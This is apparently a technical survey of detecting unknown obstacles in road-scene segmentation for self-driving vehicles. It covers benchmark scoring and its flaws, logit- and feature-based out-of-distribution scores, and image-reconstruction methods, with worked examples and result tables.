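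The benchmark averages F1 over 11 thresholds, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. Suppose an obstacle has 200 pixels, and a predicted component of 250 pixels covers 150 of them. The sIoU is 150/300, or 0.5, and the PPV is 150/250, or 0.6. The obstacle counts as found at the five thresholds below 0.5 and as missed at the other six. The prediction also counts as a false positive at the four thresholds from 0.6 upwards.

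The best of the benchmark's original methods had an AP of 85% and an FPR95 of 0.8% on the obstacle track. At a threshold of τ = 0.5, however, it found 211 of the 388 obstacles, missed 177 and produced 158 false components, which gives an F1 of 56%. An obstacle can count as missed because it was outlined poorly, so the method may have partly detected some of the 177.

A method's ranking also depends on the metric. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* reports a method that came first on the SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard for FPR95, PPV and mean F1, but fourth for AP and sixth for sIoU.

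F1 weights missed obstacles and false components equally, which may not suit a vehicle, so the team should also look at the count of each.

### Problems with the road benchmarks

Shoeb and colleagues examined the obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown and identified several problems with how they measure success.

The benchmarks score detectors only on the road and ignore alarms on buildings, trees and pavements. This makes the task easier. When Lis and colleagues limited scoring on Lost and Found to the road, AUROC values rose. A vehicle has no hand-drawn outline of the road and usually needs another network to find the road. If that network excludes a pallet from the road area, a detector that checks only that area will miss the pallet. Scoring only on the road fits the example specification, which ignores objects outside the vehicle's path, but the test should use the road area that the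 vehicle computes.

**Removing small predictions.** By default, the obstacle track deletes predicted components of fewer than 50 pixels. For the best original method, this reduced false components at τ = 0.5 from 758 to 158 and left the number of missed obstacles at 177, so the filtered results hide most of the method's scattered false alarms. The smallest labelled obstacle has only 18 pixels, so the filter would delete even a perfect outline of it. Participants can avoid the filter by submitting their own masks.

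This matters in practice for distant objects. In the example specification, the smallest object is 15 cm high and the longest range is 40 metres. The Lost and Found camera has a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so that object would appear 2,300 × 0.15 / 40, or about 9 pixels, high at that range. If it is equally wide, it covers about 74 pixels. A prediction covering only 60% of it would have about 45 pixels, and the filter would remove it.

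**Choosing the threshold with test labels.** A vehicle needs a threshold to detect obstacles, though AP and AUROC are computed without one. For component-level F1, the benchmark uses the threshold that gives each method its best pixel-level F1 on the test images. A threshold can't be chosen this way for obstacles the vehicle hasn't encountered yet. This choice also hides how sensitive each method is to the threshold, and some work well only within a narrow range. A fair test would fix the threshold on one set of objects and streets and measure F1 on another.

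Pixel-level scores in the obstacle track have little room left to improve. In the tables that Shoeb and colleagues published in 2025, the highest AP was 95.1%, with an FPR95 of 0.08%. Component-level F1, which measures how well a method finds and outlines each obstacle, has more room. The method with the highest AP had a mean F1 of only 57%, and the best F1 of any method was 78%.

Results on LostAndFound-NoKnown show another reason to read several measures together. The method with the highest F1, 73%, had an FPR95 of 100%, meaning it could reach 95% recall only by flagging every pixel. This could happen if it outlined some obstacles very well but gave no response at all to others, which you couldn't see from either number alone.

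Small samples add uncertainty to all these comparisons. If a detector finds 211 of 388 obstacles, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points, assuming the obstacles are independent. Repeated object types and streets make the real margin wider, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one detector is better.

### Tests for the example vehicle

Newer datasets cover more conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, a camera benchmark with varied weather and more complicated traffic scenes. DriveOSS partly meets Shoeb and colleagues' call for data from several sensors. However, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 78 datasets in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* and found that inconsistent or insufficient annotation was a recurring problem.

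For the object alarm in the example specification, the closest public tests are the obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown. The vehicle's developers can use them to rule out weak methods, with AP and component-level F1 as the main measures. The obstacle track's 30 public validation images are too few to set a threshold, and SegmentMeIfYouCan advises against tuning on them. The developers should stage their own obstacles at known distances up to 40 metres, on the kinds of road where the vehicle will drive, and reserve some objects and streets for the final test.

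Testing also requires long recordings of ordinary driving without obstacles. Blum and colleagues removed images without obstacles from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and every image in the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track contains an unknown object. These datasets can be used to measure false alarms around a real obstacle, but not how often the detector would raise an alarm on an empty street.

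## Scoring inputs from the network's outputs

The team building the example vehicle now has tests and needs an OOD score to evaluate with them. The easiest option is to compute one from numbers that the trained segmentation network already produces for every pixel, which requires no retraining and no images of unknown objects.

### Four scores from one set of logits

For one pixel, let z₁ to z_K be the logits of the K known classes and p₁ to p_K their softmax probabilities. Each of these scores is higher when the pixel looks less familiar:

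- Maximum softmax probability: s = 1 − max pₖ
- Entropy: s = −Σ pₖ log pₖ
- Maximum logit: s = −max zₖ
- Energy: s = −log Σ exp(zₖ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in 2016. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes have equal probability, which is 2.94 for 19 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues, who built StreetHazards, proposed the maximum logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, named after a formula in statistical physics.

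An example with three classes shows how the scores differ:

| Logits | Top probability | Entropy | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 0.004 | −10 | −10.0 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | 0.004 | −3 | −3.0 |
| (10, 10, 1) | 0.50 | 0.69 | −10 | −10.7 |

Every logit in the second row is 7 lower than in the first. Softmax cancels this shift, so the two pixels have identical probabilities and entropy, but their maximum logits and energies differ. These two scores therefore help when an unknown object resembles one known class weakly and the others even less. Liu and colleagues found such a case with a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The top probability was 1.00 for a photograph of a known class and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

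In the third row, two similar classes, such as truck and bus, both have high logits. Because they split the probability between them, the softmax score is high, as if the object were unknown. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to use the maximum logit instead.

Let m be the largest logit and r = log Σ exp(zₖ − m), which rises from 0 towards log K as the other K − 1 logits approach m. The log of the top probability is −r, the maximum-logit score is −m, and the energy is −m − r. For a given m, a larger r therefore makes a pixel look less familiar under the softmax score but more familiar under the energy score. With 19 classes, r is at most 2.94, so energy and maximum logit rank pixels almost alike if m varies between pixels by much more than that. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the scores on three networks and found that none was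 best on all three. Energy did best on MobileNetV3, while the top logit alone did best on a Swin Transformer.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how probable an input is under the training data, because training raises the logit of the correct class. However, the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, and an unknown object can have high logits too. They tested both scores on six sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, softmax wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images and energy 33%, but energy had a worse AUROC on two of the six sets.

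### ODIN's temperature and input perturbation

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", changes the maximum softmax score in two ways. The first is to divide all logits by a temperature T greater than 1. At T = 1, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (20, 2, 1) both give a top probability that rounds to 1.00. At T = 10, the top probabilities are 0.54 and 0.76, so the score shows how far the top logit is above the others. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that later studies traced ODIN's success mainly to this step, which brings the score closer to the logits. No temperature can separate (10, 2, 1) from (3, −5, −6), because the differences between the logits are the same in both sets.

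ODIN then changes the image slightly:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max pₖ)

The gradient ∇ₓ shows, for each colour value in the image x, whether increasing it would raise the top probability. ODIN changes every value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability, then runs the network on the new image x̃ and computes its softmax score. The method relies on this change raising the score more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

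The extra gradient calculation and second run make ODIN slow. On the same network and graphics card, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* measured 16.7 seconds per image for ODIN and 1.2 seconds for maximum softmax. The team would also have to choose T and ε.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

One network's output doesn't show whether another, equally well-trained network would give a different answer. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this after training, running the network several times on each image. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) gives about ten runs as typical.

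A common score for either method is predictive entropy, the entropy H of the averaged probabilities p̄. It has two parts:

H(p̄) = average entropy of the individual runs + mutual information

The average entropy measures ambiguity that remains in every run. Mutual information measures how much the runs disagree, which is the better sign of unfamiliarity. Suppose every run gives a pixel on a kerb 50% road and 50% sidewalk, while half the runs give a pixel on an unknown crate 100% road and the other half give it 100% car. Both pixels have a predictive entropy of 0.69, but the mutual information is 0 for the kerb and 0.69 for the crate. Shoeb and colleagues conclude that predictive entropy is reliable only where familiar inputs are not ambiguous. They also warn that average entropy and mutual information are often strongly correlated in practice, so mutual information may not separate unfamiliarity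 from ambiguity cleanly. Mutual information is also 0 if all ten runs give a grey board 100% road.

### Class-dependent logits and object boundaries

A single threshold on the maximum logit assumes that a value of 14 means the same for every class. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, found that it does not, because each predicted class has its own range. They correct for this with

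S = (m − μ_c) / σ_c

where c is the predicted class, and μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the maximum logit over training pixels that the network assigned to c. The OOD score is −S.

Suppose the maximum logit averages 20 for road, with a standard deviation of 2, and 10 for train, with a standard deviation of 3. A pixel on a cardboard box that the network labels "road" has a maximum logit of 14, and a typical pixel on a real train has 10. Judged by the raw maximum logit, the train looks more out-of-distribution than the box. After standardisation, the box has an OOD score of 3 and the train has a score of 0.

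False alarms also occur at the boundary between two objects, where the predicted class changes and the logits are low on both sides. Score maps therefore often show bright outlines around ordinary cars and kerbs. Jung and colleagues replace the scores near a boundary with averages of neighbouring non-boundary scores, working inwards in four steps. They then smooth the whole map with a wide filter.

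The comparison used the public images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found and the same DeepLabv3+ network for every score. FPR95 here treats unknown pixels as the positive class.

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| Entropy | 13.9% | 44.9% |
| Maximum logit | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardised maximum logit | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| The same, with boundary correction | 31.6% | 14.6% |
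| The same, with boundary correction and smoothing | 36.6% | 14.5% |

The boundary correction and smoothing work only when the maximum logits are on a common scale. When Jung and colleagues applied both to raw maximum logits, AP fell by 1.5 percentage points.

Smoothing works less well for small objects, a limitation noted in the paper. The filter samples a 7 × 7 grid of points spaced 6 pixels apart. On the 9-pixel obstacle from the example specification, less than a third of the smoothed score comes, on average, from the obstacle, and the rest comes from the road around it.

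The correction also does not help on every type of road. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, standardised maximum logits have an FPR95 of 39.5% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, compared with 72.0% for maximum softmax. On the obstacle track, softmax does better, with 16.6% compared with 36.8% for standardised logits. This is probably because μ and σ come from Cityscapes, whose roads look much like those in Lost and Found but unlike the gravel and snow in the obstacle track. If ordinary gravel has lower logits than Cityscapes asphalt, standardisation can cause the whole surface to be flagged as anomalous.

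### Results on road obstacles

The table gives AP on the two road-obstacle tests that best match the example vehicle, together with the number of obstacles found.

| Score | AP, obstacle track | AP, LostAndFound-NoKnown | Obstacles found, of 388 | False components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.72% | 30.14% | 62 | 1,503 |
| ODIN | 21.2% | 51.0% | 76 | 1,079 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.88% | 36.78% | 13 | 2,784 |
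| Deep ensemble | 1.06% | 2.89% | 23 | 3,768 |

*AP from Shoeb and colleagues, except for ODIN. ODIN's AP and all counts come from SegmentMeIfYouCan; the counts are for the obstacle track at τ = 0.5, without predictions smaller than 50 pixels.*

None of these scores would be adequate for a vehicle. Even ODIN, the best of them, missed four out of five obstacles. The ensemble's AP on the obstacle track is only about three times that of random scores.

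Dropout and ensembles perform poorly even though both entries use mutual information, so mixing ambiguity with unfamiliarity does not explain their results. Chan and colleagues suggest that dropout may respond to unfamiliar surroundings instead of unknown objects. This fits dropout's much higher AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown, which has the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

These entries use several older networks, mostly variants of DeepLab. The softmax and ODIN entries use a DeepLabv3+ network that scored 90.3% on Cityscapes for mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average overlap between predicted and true class regions. The dropout entry uses a version that scored 80.3%. The gap between softmax and dropout on the obstacle track may therefore be partly due to the difference in networks.

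### Tests on newer networks

Better networks improve these scores considerably. Shoeb and colleagues applied the maximum logit to a network built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and got an AP of 42.7% on the obstacle track and 60.2% on LostAndFound-NoKnown before any training with outliers. Softmax entropy matched it on the obstacle track but reached only 36.9% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. On the obstacle track, both remain far below the best specialised method, which reached 95.1%.

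*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) gives another example of what a newer network can do without extra training. Its detector, built on InternImage-L, has an AP of 50.0% on RoadAnomaly, where Jung and colleagues measured 20.6% for maximum softmax and 25.8% for their own method. Its FPR95 is still 61.6%, so a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels also flags 61.6% of the ordinary ones.

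Published baseline results can be years old. For maximum softmax on RoadAnomaly, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the same figures that Jung and colleagues published five years earlier. Comparing a new scoring method with old figures can credit the method with gains that come from a newer network. The team should compute the simple scores on its own network before trying anything more complicated. The best score may also change with the sensor. Among the softmax, entropy and energy scores that Yan and colleagues tried on lidar, the best one depended on the network.

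### Low cost and confident mistakes

The main argument for output scores is that they add little processing time and leave the known-class labels unchanged until an alarm overrides them. Standardising the maximum logits increased Jung and colleagues' processing time from 60.5 to 61.4 milliseconds per two-megapixel image, and boundary correction and smoothing brought it to 75.0. Zhao and colleagues add that such scores suit a network bought from a supplier, because they need neither its internal parameters nor its training data. This is true of the four basic scores, but ODIN needs gradients and standardised logits need training statistics. A buyer should also ask for the logits, because the maximum logit and the energy can't be calculated from the probabilities alone.

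These scores typically fail when the network confidently gives an unknown object a known label, such as labeling a dog as road. If the dog gets a high road logit and low logits for every other class, all four basic scores are low and the score map shows nothing unusual. A threshold low enough to catch the dog can cause so many false alarms that the rest of the output is useless. Jung and colleagues set each method's threshold to find 95% of the unknown pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, then applied it to ordinary Cityscapes images. False alarms reduced the network's mIoU from 80% to 19% with maximum softmax, 26% with maximum logit and 69% with their full method.

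To check for this failure, the team can group missed obstacles by the label the network gave them. If most are labelled "road" with high logits, switching between output scores is unlikely to help, and the detector needs information from elsewhere in the network. For example, *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) combines energy with a score based on the network's internal features.

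## Scoring inputs by feature density and distance

A network that confidently labels a dog as road may still compute different internal values for the dog than for real road. Before it computes the logits, a segmentation network represents each location in the image as a list of numbers called a feature vector, h. If h has 1,024 numbers, it is a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, where similar-looking content tends to lie close together. The last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. With 19 classes, h can then move in at least 1,005 independent directions without changing any logit. Scores based on logits or probabilities miss differences along those directions.

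Feature-based detectors record where the training features lie and give a high OOD score to an input whose features are far from them or in a sparsely populated region. Their results depend on which layer the features come from. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared layers of a 24-layer DINOv2 model and got the best results from layers 16 and 21. Features from the first half of the network were not abstract enough, and those from the final layer were less informative.

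### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score measures distance relative to the spread of each class:

1. Run the training images through the network and group the feature vectors by their labelled class.
2. For each class c, compute the mean vector μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. Score a new vector by its squared distance to the nearest class:

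s(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose the class "road" has two features, each with a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3, so they usually rise and fall together. For a vector that differs from the class mean by (a, b), the formula becomes (4a² − 6ab + 4b²) / 7. Point A differs by (2, 2) and point B by (2, −2). Both are an ordinary distance of 2.8 from the mean, and each of their features is one standard deviation from its average. But A scores about 1.1 and B scores 8, because B has one feature high and the other low, which rarely happens on real road.

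The method is slow on images because it repeats a large matrix calculation for every class at every location. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* measured 63.6 seconds per image, more than 50 times as long as maximum softmax took on the same network and graphics card.

It also assumes that the features of each class form a single oval cloud. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024) point out in *PixOOD* that a wheel and a windshield look completely different, although both belong to the class "car". The mean of the car features may therefore lie in a region that contains none of them.

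### Nearest neighbours, mixtures and flows

A k-nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It stores training vectors and scores a new one by its distance to the k-th closest:

s(h) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single mislabelled or odd training example. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* describes a 2023 method, cDNP, that applies this idea to the features of trained segmentation networks.

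A Gaussian mixture summarises the training vectors as M overlapping clouds, each with a weight π_m, a mean and a covariance matrix:

p(h) = Σₘ πₘ N(h; μₘ, Σₘ), with s(h) = −log p(h)

Here N is the density of a normal distribution. With one normal distribution per class, this is the model behind the Mahalanobis score, which uses only the distance to the nearest distribution. With several per class, wheels and windshields can have separate distributions.

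A normalising flow is a neural network f that transforms the training features into a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one. The transformation must be invertible, so the density of the original features follows from

log p(h) = log p_U(f(h)) + log |det(∂f/∂h)|

where p_U is the simple density. The second term corrects for stretching. In one dimension, if f doubles small distances around a point, the density there is twice p_U(f(h)).

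The table compares resource requirements for 19 classes and 1,024 features stored as 32-bit numbers. The figures are based on one vector per 14 × 14-pixel patch, as in DINOv2, which gives 10,658 vectors for a two-megapixel image.

| Method | Memory | Multiplications per vector |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one covariance matrix per class | 80 MB | 20 million |
| Nearest neighbours, all patches from 1,000 images | 44 GB | 11 billion |
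| Mixture, five clouds per class, correlations ignored | Under 1 MB | 0.2 million |
| Normalising flow | Weights of the flow network | One pass through the flow |

In practice, a nearest-neighbour detector must either store only a sample of the vectors or use an approximate search. The computing resources a flow needs don't grow with the training set, but they can still be considerable. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* measured 10.7 seconds per image for a flow-based detector and 2.0 seconds for the same type of network with one extra output class.

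### High likelihoods for unfamiliar data

The likelihood p(x) can fail badly as a measure of familiarity, though it seems a natural choice. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. The paper concludes that likelihood alone cannot identify inputs like the training data. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the problem is particularly common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

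Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, also found that a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. They traced this to flows trained on raw pixels learning mainly how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is similar in many kinds of image. Changing the design of the flow's layers made it respond more to content and improved detection.

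A second explanation is that the point of highest density can be far from nearly all samples. In a standard normal distribution over 1,024 features, density is highest at the zero vector, but almost every sample has a length close to √1,024, or 32. The density at zero is about e⁵¹² times the density at a typical sample, so an input whose features are all average can have a higher likelihood than any training example. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, so that unusually high values are also flagged. This test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the known problem cases.

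*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that "typical" depends on what is measured. The zero vector is very unusual in its length, but the average of its components is exactly what one would expect. The paper argues that a detector should estimate the probability that x is OOD. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to a likelihood ratio:

P(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

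A one-dimensional example from the paper shows the difference. ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ID density is lower at x = −3 than at x = 2, so a density score ranks −3 as more likely to be OOD. But the OOD density is only 0.0003 times the ID density at −3, and 7.4 times the ID density at 2. Even with a perfect model of the ID density, the density score has an AUROC of only 86%, compared with 92% for the likelihood ratio.

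The ratio also stays the same when the features are rescaled, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. But p(x | OOD) is unknown, so a detector must either assume it or learn it from proxy outliers.

### Embedding density on familiar and unfamiliar roads

Fishyscapes (Blum et al.) applied a normalising flow to intermediate features of a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network. The resulting score, called embedding density, performs very differently on the two road-obstacle tests that best match the example vehicle.

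| Score | AP, LostAndFound-NoKnown | AP, obstacle track | Trained with proxy outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 30.14% | 15.72% | No |
| Mahalanobis | 55.0% | 20.9% | No |
| Embedding density | 61.70% | 0.82% | No |
| FlowEneDet | 79.75% | 73.71% | No |
| DenseHybrid | 78.67% | 87.08% | Yes |
| PixOOD | 85.07% | 88.90% | No |

*Figures from Shoeb and colleagues, except for Mahalanobis, which comes from SegmentMeIfYouCan. The underlying networks differ.*

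On LostAndFound-NoKnown, recorded with the Cityscapes camera setup, embedding density has twice the AP of maximum softmax. On the obstacle track, its AP is less than three times that of random scores. At τ = 0.5 it found 144 of the 388 obstacles, nearly twice as many as ODIN, but it also produced 11,037 false components, about 34 per image. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* attributes the poor result to the change of scene, especially the varied road surfaces. The flow learned the features of Cityscapes roads, so gravel and snow have a low density even when nothing is lying on them.

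Familiar scenes do not guarantee good results, however. On the public images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, embedding density has an AP of only 8.9%, compared with 32.9% for Mahalanobis. Those scenes also resemble Cityscapes, but the evaluation includes buildings and trees as well as the road. Shoeb and colleagues note that a density score can confuse rare examples within the training distribution with unknown objects, because both have low density. This is a likely source of false alarms in any setting.

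The two newer methods, one flow-based and one hybrid, also train on mistakes or outliers. FlowEneDet attaches a small flow network to an existing segmentation network and trains it to separate correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones. This brings it closer to predicting errors, which Guérin and colleagues consider the real task. DenseHybrid combines a density model of the known classes with a classifier trained on proxy outliers, so its good result on the obstacle track does not show that density alone is enough.

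### PixOOD and its likelihood ratio

PixOOD uses features from DINOv2 and leaves that model's weights unchanged. It needs no proxy outliers, which Vojíř and colleagues reject because choosing them means assuming what anomalies look like. For each image patch, the method works as follows:

1. DINOv2 computes a vector of 1,024 features.
2. For each known class, PixOOD reduces the vector to two numbers: a logit from a small classifier and the distance to the nearest prototype. Prototypes are representative vectors for the class, so wheels and windshields can have separate ones.
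3. It divides the density of these two numbers for training patches of that class by an assumed OOD density, a very broad normal distribution.
4. It computes F_c, the share of training patches of class c whose ratio is no higher. The OOD score is 1 − max F_c, so a patch scores high only if it fits every known class badly.

Reducing the features to two numbers makes the assumed OOD density more plausible, since it would be very hard to guess a reasonable density in 1,024 dimensions. Prototypes also need less memory, about 78 MB with 1,000 per class, compared with 44 GB for the nearest-neighbour example.

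At a score threshold of 0.95, PixOOD should flag no more than 5% of ordinary patches, but that could still mean about 530 false alarms in a two-megapixel image. Limiting them to roughly one would require a threshold of 0.9999. These limits hold only while ordinary patches resemble the training data.

PixOOD's AP hardly differs between the two road tests, but the likelihood ratio may not be the only reason. DINOv2 was trained on a far wider range of images than Cityscapes contains, so gravel and snow are less likely to produce strange features. Even the simple maximum logit performed fairly well on the obstacle track when Shoeb and colleagues computed it with a DINOv2 network, so better features probably explain part of PixOOD's advantage over embedding density. PixOOD is weaker at outlining whole obstacles, with a mean component-level F1 of 51% on the obstacle track, compared with 78% for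 the best method.

de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, tested the method with a smaller DINOv2 model on the unfiltered Lost and Found images. AP was 87.5% when they scored only the road area and 0.2% when they scored the whole image. They blame false alarms away from the road. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because correct alarms on unlabelled objects there count as false. Even so, a vehicle that relies on PixOOD needs a dependable outline of the road.

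The same team increased the speed on an embedded computer from about 4 to 75 frames per second, mainly by moving the scoring to the graphics processor and compiling the whole pipeline for it. These speeds are for images 640 pixels wide, but the accuracy figures come from images 2,048 pixels wide. At 40 metres, the smallest obstacle in the example specification is 9 pixels high in the larger image and less than 3 in the smaller one, while a DINOv2 patch is 14 pixels high. The developers should therefore measure accuracy at the resolution they plan to use.

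### Distance and membership

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that being far from the training features is not the same as coming from a different distribution. Training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that don't help separate its own classes. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and the OOD images showed dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

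Useful differences can also be lost among irrelevant ones. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the true OOD images to select the most informative feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so no selection made in advance suits every unknown object.

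In one experiment, gradually replacing the covariance matrix of a Gaussian mixture with one that ignores the spread of the data made the model describe the training features less accurately but detect new categories better.

Larger models reduce the problem without removing it. The researchers trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features from the largest DINOv2 model, an advantage no real detector has. Its AUROC was still below 95% on new categories that resembled the known ones. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the two groups better.

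These experiments used image classification and text. An obstacle often differs more from the road around it than a dog does from a cat, and PixOOD shows that distance can be informative when the features are rich enough. PixOOD also partly provides the likelihood ratio called for, although it assumes the OOD density. Overlap is still a problem for any score computed from the same features. If grey cardboard has the same features as asphalt, neither a distance nor a ratio can separate them.

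Before comparing scores, the team building the example vehicle can check for such overlap by training a simple classifier to separate the features of staged obstacles from those of ordinary road, then testing it on obstacles and streets left out of training. If even this classifier fails on a type of obstacle, changing the features is likely to help more than changing the distance formula.

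## Segmenting unknown obstacles by image reconstruction and by masks

Scoring each pixel or patch separately often produces scattered alarms, but the object alarm in the example specification needs one connected region per obstacle. Two families of methods are designed to outline whole obstacles. Reconstruction methods redraw the scene and flag places where the result differs from the camera image. Mask-based methods use a network that outlines whole regions and then classifies them, and they flag any part of the scene outside the regions assigned to known classes.

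### Redrawing a scene from its labels

A dog confidently labelled "road" defeats the output scores, but reconstruction can turn the wrong label into evidence. If a generator draws a street from the label map alone, it draws plain asphalt where the dog is standing, and the dog shows up as a difference between the two images. Lis and colleagues call this image resynthesis. Their detector runs three networks in sequence:

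1. A segmentation network labels every pixel.
2. A generator draws a realistic street scene from those labels.
3. A discrepancy network compares the drawing with the camera image and gives each pixel an OOD score.

The discrepancy network receives the label map and uses features from a pretrained image network to compare the two images at several scales. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because the label "car" does not include the car's colour, so the reconstructed car may differ in colour from the original.

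Training requires no unknown objects. Lis and colleagues took correct label maps from Cityscapes, relabeled randomly chosen objects as another known class, and used the generator to produce images from the altered maps. The discrepancy network learned to mark the outlines of the altered objects.

Earlier reconstruction methods used autoencoders, which compress an image and then restore it. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to return a lower-quality copy of the whole image, including any unknown object, so comparing the copy with the original reveals little. Regenerating the image from a label map avoids this because the map has no class for the unknown object.

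The method can miss an unknown object that resembles the class assigned to it. In the paper's examples, the detector missed animals labelled as people and a load of hay labelled as vegetation. The vehicle would still have some warning in these cases, since the label map shows something other than road. The detector also raised false alarms on an unusual fence and a dark sky, which both belong to known classes.

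### SynBoost and its uncertainty maps

*SynBoost* is the method introduced in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*. The paper describes three ways in which a segmentation network can mislabel an unknown object:

- It gives the whole object one wrong class, such as "person" for a bird.
- It splits the object into several classes, such as person, vegetation and terrain for a dog.
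- It merges the object with its background, such as boxes labelled as road.

Resynthesis works poorly when the network splits the object into a patchwork of labels, because the generator cannot produce a sensible image from them and the comparison becomes unreliable. Entropy is useful in this case because the network is uncertain, but it is often low in the other two cases. SynBoost therefore gives its comparison network three additional maps. Two measure uncertainty, using the softmax entropy and the gap between the two highest class probabilities. The third measures how much the features of the generated image differ from those of the camera image.

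SynBoost also trains on void regions, which it treats as examples of unknown objects. The segmentation network's predictions in these regions include all three kinds of mistake, whereas swapping labels imitates only the first. The drawback is that SynBoost's training now uses outlier examples.

The paper reports the effect of each change on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, averaged over five training runs. Void regions raised AP from 15% to 39%, and the uncertainty maps raised it to 58%. Averaging the comparison network's output with the uncertainty maps then lowered AP to 55% but reduced FPR95 from 66% to 40%. AP varied by several points between runs, so the small drop in AP is less certain than the two large gains.

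### Reconstructing only the road

*Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (Vojíř, Šipka and colleagues, 2021) introduced JSRNet, which learns to reconstruct only the road surface, since a road obstacle detector doesn't need to reconstruct buildings and trees. All information for the reconstruction passes through a bottleneck, a layer with few values. The network learns to use this limited capacity for the appearance of roads, so it should reconstruct obstacles badly. JSRNet combines the reconstruction error with the output of an existing segmentation network.

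Image reconstruction works much better on familiar roads than on new ones. JSRNet's AP is 74.17% on LostAndFound-NoKnown but 28.09% on the obstacle track, where it probably also reconstructs gravel and snow badly. Embedding density also works worse on new roads.

Vojíř and Matas (2023) changed this design in *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches*. Their method, DaCUP, has a bottleneck that can represent several distinct types of road. It also compares patches within the same image. On a gravel road, a patch of gravel has many close matches nearby, while a box has few. Shoeb and colleagues describe a further step that removes false alarms by inpainting, or filling in a region from its surroundings. If the result matches the original, the region was probably ordinary road. DaCUP's AP is about 81% on both datasets, which suggests that these changes largely solved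 JSRNet's problem with new surfaces.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to training data, offer another way to measure reconstruction. The diffusion-based method DOoD (2024) computes an OOD score for each pixel from the denoising result, without having to draw a complete street from a label map.

| Method | What it reconstructs | AP, obstacle track | AP, LostAndFound-NoKnown | FPR95, obstacle track | Mean F1, obstacle track |
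|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis | Whole scene | 37.71% | 57.08% | 4.70% | 8.38% |
| SynBoost | Whole scene | 71.34% | – | 3.15% | 37.57% |
| JSRNet | Road | 28.09% | 74.17% | 28.86% | 11.02% |
| DaCUP | Road | 81.50% | 81.37% | 1.13% | 46.01% |
| DOoD | Noisy data | 64.30% | 79.50% | 2.60% | 24.10% |

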